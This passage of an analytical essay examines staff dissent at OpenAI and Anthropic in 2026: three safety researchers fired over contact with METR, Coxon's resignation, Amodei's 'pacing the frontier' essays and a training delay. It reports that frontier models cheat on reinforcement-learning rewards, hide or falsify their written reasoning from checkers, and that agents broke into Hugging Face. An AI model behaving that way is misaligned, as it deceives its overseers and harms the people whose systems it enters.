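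John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, went further and wrote that labs should start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government. That would have given OpenAI's staff something to ask of the company, but it was a personal comment that the other signers had not agreed to.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1, the day after news of Brockman's donation broke.

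Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. METR had published a detailed report in late August. Both men also specialized in monitorability, meaning how well people or other programs can check the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

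OpenAI first said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depended on. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its information policies. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) relayed reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI did not say what the three had shared or with whom.

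Korbak gave a more specific account. He said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. According to Korbak, OpenAI explained verbally, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

OpenAI did not mention METR in its public explanation. It denied retaliating, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). But Balesni said he believed the researchers had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

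### The researchers' letter

On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal oversight bodies. The table shows how Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the accusations and rumors they knew of.

| Accusation or rumor | Their answer | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| They told *The Information*, a news site, about a new and less monitorable kind of model | None of them was the source, and the article harmed their own work | Who the source was |
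| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | He tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing | What he shared, and whether a written rule forbade it |
| Balesni shared too much with other organizations | Board members and senior executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details first | Whether anyone approved the particular documents |
| Wang read an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | Whether OpenAI disputes this |
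| Someone shared a memo written for the board | OpenAI never raised this with them, and they believe the assumption behind it is mistaken | What the memo was, and who shared it |

The main disagreement is over how clear the rules were. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Korbak and colleagues replied that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was making policy as it went along. Both could be right if OpenAI had a clear general rule about confidential information but had not worked out how it applied to an outside investigator.

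The researchers wrote that Korbak "made every effort to act within OpenAI's policies", but they did not say that he never broke one. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling what its employees share with outsiders, even when the recipient is an auditor and the employee means well. But an auditor who sees only what managers have approved can't investigate those managers very effectively, so somebody in Korbak's position would have had to use some judgment about what to share.

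OpenAI may have had good reasons for withholding details, such as the privacy of the people involved or the risk of a lawsuit. But other employees had to decide whether to believe an accusation without seeing the evidence, as they had in November 2023. Those who worked with outside safety groups also couldn't tell which of their own habits might get them dismissed.

California's whistleblower law probably would not have helped Korbak much. It covers reports to public officials or to people inside the company, not to an outside group like METR. And Korbak's main defense was that he was doing ordinary work, not that he had blown the whistle.

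### An appeal to colleagues

The three wrote that OpenAI's mission had been "central to our lives" and that they were immensely proud to have worked there, which is how people talk when they identify strongly with an organization. Their writing also fits Packer's description of dissent, because they were trying to change OpenAI even after it dismissed them.

They recommended that OpenAI keep Altman's public promise of September 12 to embed outside safety auditors in the company. They also recommended that it stop developing models in ways that make them harder to monitor, and that it publicly reaffirm that staff could raise concerns and work with outside experts, with clear written rules on what was allowed.

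They ended by urging former colleagues "to keep holding OpenAI to its mission" and repeating the 2023 slogan that OpenAI is nothing without its people. Staff had first used the slogan to support their executives, and the three were now reminding colleagues that they could use the same power against management. They did not ask anyone to threaten to leave, though that threat had made the slogan effective in 2023. Wang was blunter in a separate post, warning that more people would be pushed out "unless the employees take a stand now".

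OpenAI responded the next day with its public statement and a memo to staff. It is hard to measure how much the dismissals frightened people, because anyone they silenced would be unlikely to say so. The researchers had an incentive to describe the damage in strong terms, but their warning was plausible. People whose jobs involved talking to outside groups had just seen OpenAI dismiss a colleague, by his account for doing the same.

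### The embedded assessors

OpenAI later announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each will assess OpenAI's work from inside the company, within an agreed scope, and publish its findings independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the findings and ask for a delay in publication.

The agreements met much of the letter's first recommendation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI kept working with it. OpenAI also chose Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member. That counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted to end outside scrutiny altogether.

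But the letter can't have been the original cause, since Altman had made the promise almost four weeks earlier. At most it made the promise harder to drop. The Hugging Face incident had also given OpenAI a strong reason to show governments and customers that someone independent was checking its work.

The new arrangement may reduce the kind of uncertainty that surrounded Korbak's job, if staff know what they can tell an assessor. It could also reduce staff influence. An employee who decides what an outside investigator needs to see has some power over how the company appears to the public. A contract with a defined scope moves much of that decision to the people who negotiate it. Whether scrutiny becomes stronger or weaker will depend on that scope and on how often OpenAI uses its right to redact.

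### Mission, scarce skills and outside pressure

These employees asked for tighter regulation of their own industry and for outsiders to inspect their work, not for more pay or computing power, so scarcity doesn't explain what they wanted. Equity is an even worse explanation, because stricter rules could make OpenAI's shares less valuable. Safety researchers may benefit when governments require more safety research, and that could be part of the motive for some, but it hardly accounts for someone giving away $428,000.

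Scarce skills better explain why executives listened, but they did not protect everyone who had them. In October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni, who were experts in a very small field, along with Wang, a program manager whose role was probably easier to fill. OpenAI could replace three people, or manage without them, much more easily than it could cope with several hundred leaving. Specialists in monitoring models may also have less leverage than those who make models more capable, since a company can release its next product without monitoring specialists but perhaps not without capability researchers.

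OpenAI was under outside pressure almost every time it changed course. Illinois and California were already writing laws, and the Hugging Face incident had made independent assessment look necessary. Brockman's decision is the clearest sign of staff influence because he explained it to employees and kept it from everyone else. It also cost the company little, because the money was his own.

Staff thus did best when they asked OpenAI to accept something that politicians or the public also wanted. OpenAI was least tolerant when it believed that employees had taken control of confidential information. This pattern could fit a company that dismissed people for leaking but encouraged every other kind of dissent, or one that used its confidentiality rules to remove critics. OpenAI has not published enough about the October cases for outsiders to tell which.

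### Should researchers shape a company's politics?

Some people in Washington think the researchers have too much influence. Sources told Curi that policymakers were frustrated that AI companies sometimes opposed proposals and sometimes supported them. One source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to an AI safety agreement it had recently signed with the president.

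The complaint has some force, because a government that negotiates with a company needs to know that the company will keep its agreements. If every deal also has to satisfy a few hundred scientists, the executives who meet with officials may have no power to commit anyone. The researchers are also a narrow group of highly paid people who mostly work in one industry, and a single employee supplied 93 percent of the money Guardrails Alliance received from staff.

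Nobody elected the researchers, Brockman or Lehane, so the researchers' critics can't easily object to them on that ground. The choice inside OpenAI was between two unelected groups that wanted to influence the same laws. Researchers know more than lobbyists about how the models behave, and Korbak and colleagues argued that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". This is a better argument for hearing researchers' evidence than for letting them choose the policy, because knowing about a risk doesn't tell anyone how much economic growth to give up to reduce it.

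The employees who backed SB 315 or signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted officials to have more power over AI companies, including their own, and legislators could still refuse. The democratic objection to staff influence over military contracts therefore has much less force here. Staff influence is harder to defend when employees privately threaten to resign, because the public sees a company change its position without learning who demanded it or why. Brockman's Slack message stayed out of the news for more than three months.

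## Dissent at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic employees who had publicly endorsed a harsh attack on their company apparently kept their jobs in the fall of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he mostly agreed with the attack. Employees risk less by voicing a fear that their chief executive shares, but once he has agreed with them, they may find it harder to explain what they still want him to do.

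### Two resignations

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that month that researchers who built safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within about a week. They left shortly before Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a weaker one, so they weren't reacting to the published change. According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Sharma's announcement got about a million views, and people inside the companies had usually stayed silent about such resignations.

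Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8. In the first of seven posts on X, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Five days later, that post had 169 million views. He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admitted their fear in private but tried to sound sensible in the press.

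According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they faced, though he did not call it fake. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead.

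Coxon's grievance was unusual because he was accusing Anthropic of doing roughly what it had always said it would do. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he could point to computing power that the company had promised his team. Anthropic's leaders had argued since its founding that a careful lab needed to be at the frontier, and Coxon thought this belief had locked them into a race. He could hardly say that Anthropic had misled him, since it had published the argument years before he joined.

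His experience also limits what his testimony can establish. He had spent about three years at the two companies but only four months at Anthropic, and paddo cites a report that he joined as late as July. He worked on pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. That gave him a good view of how fast models were improving, but he was not responsible for making them safe.

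Coxon gave up money to leave. Anthropic employees' equity starts to vest after six months, and he left two months before that. If he had stayed quiet until November, he would have had some shares when the company listed. The equity he kept in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, is a poor explanation for what he did. Bad publicity for Anthropic could have helped OpenAI, but he attacked OpenAI in the same posts and said he was leaving the industry.

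### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Stanciuc also quotes him as writing that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

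The 10 percent is one person's estimate, and nobody knows how to measure such a probability. A colleague who wants to hold Anthropic to its word could make more use of the admission that the company has no plan, because it came from someone whose job is to help produce one. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would sound the alarm if safety looked close to unsolvable. Having no plan yet doesn't mean the problem is unsolvable, but an employee could now reasonably ask how long Anthropic would go without a plan before treating that as evidence that it is.

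Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Many colleagues were apparently relieved. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report on an internal group chat, where one employee wrote that Coxon had merely made public what they had all been saying. About a dozen employees at OpenAI, Meta and Google described more cautious organizing through encrypted chats and private dinners. Some of these efforts were meant to persuade executives to pause development.

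Nobody has reported that Anthropic punished Hubinger, Marks or Benton, and reporters still described Hubinger as its alignment lead in late November. Anthropic looks more tolerant than OpenAI partly because the cases differ. OpenAI accused the people it dismissed of mishandling information, while Anthropic's researchers had only given their opinions. Two OpenAI safety employees also called publicly for a slowdown that week, with no reported consequences. Hubinger had defended Anthropic's intentions, which made his reply easier for executives to accept than a demand to stop training models.

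His reply could still have cost the company money. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* described the warning as a possible complication for Anthropic's stock-market listing, then about ten weeks away. If equity were the main reason staff stayed loyal, they should have avoided alarming investors until they could sell their shares, but several did the opposite. Investors might have admired their candor, but few people would warn of human extinction to raise a share price.

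### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face incident in July also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

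The table compares his position with Coxon's.

| Question | Coxon | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is the danger? | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | Agents could soon do catastrophic damage, and companies could lose control of AI |
| What makes it worse? | A race in which each company thinks it must get there first | Commercial incentives, and AI that speeds up its own development |
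| Should companies stop improving their models? | A temporary ban may be necessary | No, but they should improve them more slowly |
| Who should decide? | Not private companies alone | Anthropic acts first, then companies and democratic governments coordinate, then the rest of the world |
| Why not stop alone? | Believing that nobody else will act responsibly keeps the race going | Not building AI gives up its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers |

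They agreed about the danger, but Amodei said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thought researchers could learn far more from current models, and that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for using the time well, but not a reason to prefer a slowdown to a temporary halt, since researchers could study the same models during a halt.

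On who should decide, paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement was a way to keep control. That is partly unfair, since Amodei wrote that society must have a say and two of his three steps required other people's consent. But those two steps depended on governments, and President Trump called the proposed slowdown a "HOAX". Until governments acted, Anthropic would keep setting its own pace, which Coxon had objected to.

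Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A company in the lead gives up less than its rivals if everyone slows down together. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have been sincere, but what Anthropic does when it has to slow down alone is a better test of that.

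Coxon probably didn't prompt Amodei's essay. Its launch involved several chief executives, which suggests that Amodei had been preparing it for some time. But his term for the policy, "pacing the frontier", came from staff, and he linked it to the July petition. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the petition. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, signed it too, so the idea had support in Anthropic's leadership before Coxon left.

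### Outside evaluators inside the company

Amodei committed Anthropic to his first step immediately. In October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and many of the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in certain narrow categories. The evaluators can say whether they think a removal was justified.

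The arrangement also helps staff, because Anthropic encourages them to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. An employee who thinks a manager has ignored a problem can tell a knowledgeable outsider without leaking anything. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, who said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. An Anthropic employee in his position could have cited a published statement.

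METR's first results that fall came in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then. This gave some outside support to staff who suspected that the company was underestimating its models.

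The same day, METR published a second document on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR said it could freely share its main conclusions but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could speed up other developers.

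That concern is reasonable, since publishing methods for faster progress would not slow the race. But for this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had announced for the embedded team in October. Readers have to trust METR's judgment without seeing most of what supports it. That is still better than trusting Anthropic's judgment alone, because METR doesn't profit from model sales.

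### A listed company with a mission

Shortly after Anthropic's listing on November 19, Amodei said in a statement that the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*).

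The pledge gives staff a clear sentence to quote but no way to enforce it. The phrase "as long as is necessary" also requires someone to judge when the company is confident enough. If managers are confident and the safety team isn't, both can say they are keeping the promise.

The co-founders are in a better position to keep Anthropic's word than most chief executives would be. Outside investors can't outvote them on most matters, so Amodei would have trouble blaming investors if Anthropic rushed out a model. But investors can still sell. The stock fell below its $83 offering price within days of the listing, when many employees couldn't sell their shares. Business pressure at Anthropic may come partly from colleagues who are watching their savings shrink, which the co-founders' voting control can't prevent.

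The company had accepted some political and commercial losses before the listing, most visibly when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Amodei's pledge will be harder to keep when delay helps a competitor and customers and reporters can't see what the company is giving up.

### Doubts about unreleased models

Five days after the listing, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop: Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates.

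They worried about reinforcement learning, a part of training in which developers reward models for passing tests, because more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models also sometimes hid their written reasoning or gave the people checking it a misleading version. If so, passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

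Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated keeping the best models for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse, but a company could still use those models to build more powerful ones, so it might do little to address fears of recursive self-improvement.

Some researchers and employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This suggests that executives' public agreement had not reassured everyone. But the sources were anonymous and came from inside and outside both companies, so it's hard to know how many people at Anthropic felt this way.

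OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good point because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been running on unreleased models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even when doing so was costly, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither company said what it would do if its own safety researchers thought a model should never be released.

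### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei gave details of the delay on November 30. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to The Straits Times, the company used the time to move more people to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

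He said no security incident had prompted the delay. That makes the delay better evidence of restraint than the pauses in testing that Anthropic and OpenAI announced after their agents broke into other people's computers. But better security also protects trade secrets, so Anthropic had a commercial reason for some of that work.

He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time, and that even a short one would keep the company from immediately using a new model to develop its successor.

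Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how little Anthropic was willing to do so. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50. He now thought the proposed speed was closer to 85, and that the driver ought to stop.

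Some arithmetic supports the complaint. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait. By Amodei's own standard, Anthropic's voluntary wait is much too short. He would presumably answer that a company waiting 90 days by itself might lose its lead, and with it its influence over others.

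### Recruits as messengers

Amodei defends that influence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) with an example from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of them attracted by a responsible practice it was known for. When one of these recruits accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them this.

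If he is right, mission-driven hiring gives researchers real power over the labs they reject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that candidates might praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits value. The method also works only while someone is choosing an employer. Once researchers have accepted Anthropic's offer, they can use it on Anthropic only by leaving and saying why, as Coxon did.

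Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's larger strategy of trying to lead the race so that its good practices become influential. He argues that this encourages others to copy its speed as well as its safeguards. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He still regards stopping as "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

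### Does agreement change policy or absorb dissent?

On a hopeful reading of these events, Anthropic lets people speak freely and acts on what they say. Its employees publicly endorsed an alarming criticism without any reported punishment, and within three months the company had let in outside evaluators, postponed a training run and adopted a short wait. Amodei has also given staff much more to hold him to, since they can quote his figure of 60 to 90 days whenever someone describes 14 days as enough.

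On the other reading, a chief executive who shares his staff's fears, and says he is acting on them, can make the gap between the company's conduct and its mission seem smaller than it is. In Packer's model, that would make loyal staff less likely to object. Employees may then wait for him to act instead of organizing, even if he rejects the remedy they want. Coxon suggested a ban and objected to private companies making the decision alone. Anthropic has accepted neither a halt nor an outside veto, and Amodei and his colleagues still decide when to train the next model.

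So far the evidence suggests that shared purpose helps staff hold Anthropic to its word on small matters but ties them to its leaders on large ones. Even the small changes may owe little to dissent, since security incidents, the prospect of new laws and a White House agreement in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators all pushed Anthropic in the same direction. Amodei has not said that staff persuaded him to delay training.

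A few decisions would help to tell the two readings apart.

| Decision | Sign that dissent changes policy | Sign that agreement absorbs it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the delayed training run in January 2027 | Anthropic says what it was waiting for, and waits longer if its safety staff aren't satisfied | Training starts on schedule with no account of what had to improve |
| The 14-day wait | Anthropic lengthens it toward 60 days before any law requires it | Anthropic leaves it at 14 days, or drops it when a rival catches up |
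| A critical report from METR | Anthropic changes a plan and lets METR publish most of the evidence | Anthropic welcomes the report, redacts the evidence and carries on |
| Releasing a valuable model that safety staff distrust | Anthropic holds it back until they are satisfied | Anthropic releases it over their objections and says it shares their concern |
| An employee's public call for a halt | The employee keeps a comparable job and gets a specific answer | The employee loses influence, or gets only sympathy |

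The January decision comes first and may be the most informative. Many employees will still be unable to sell most of their shares, and a longer delay could lower the share price. If Hubinger's team asked for more time while OpenAI was preparing a stronger model, Amodei would have to choose between his safety staff and Anthropic's competitive position. But if everyone at Anthropic agrees that the model is ready, training could start on time whether shared purpose lets staff hold the lab to its word or ties them to its leaders, and outsiders would learn very little.
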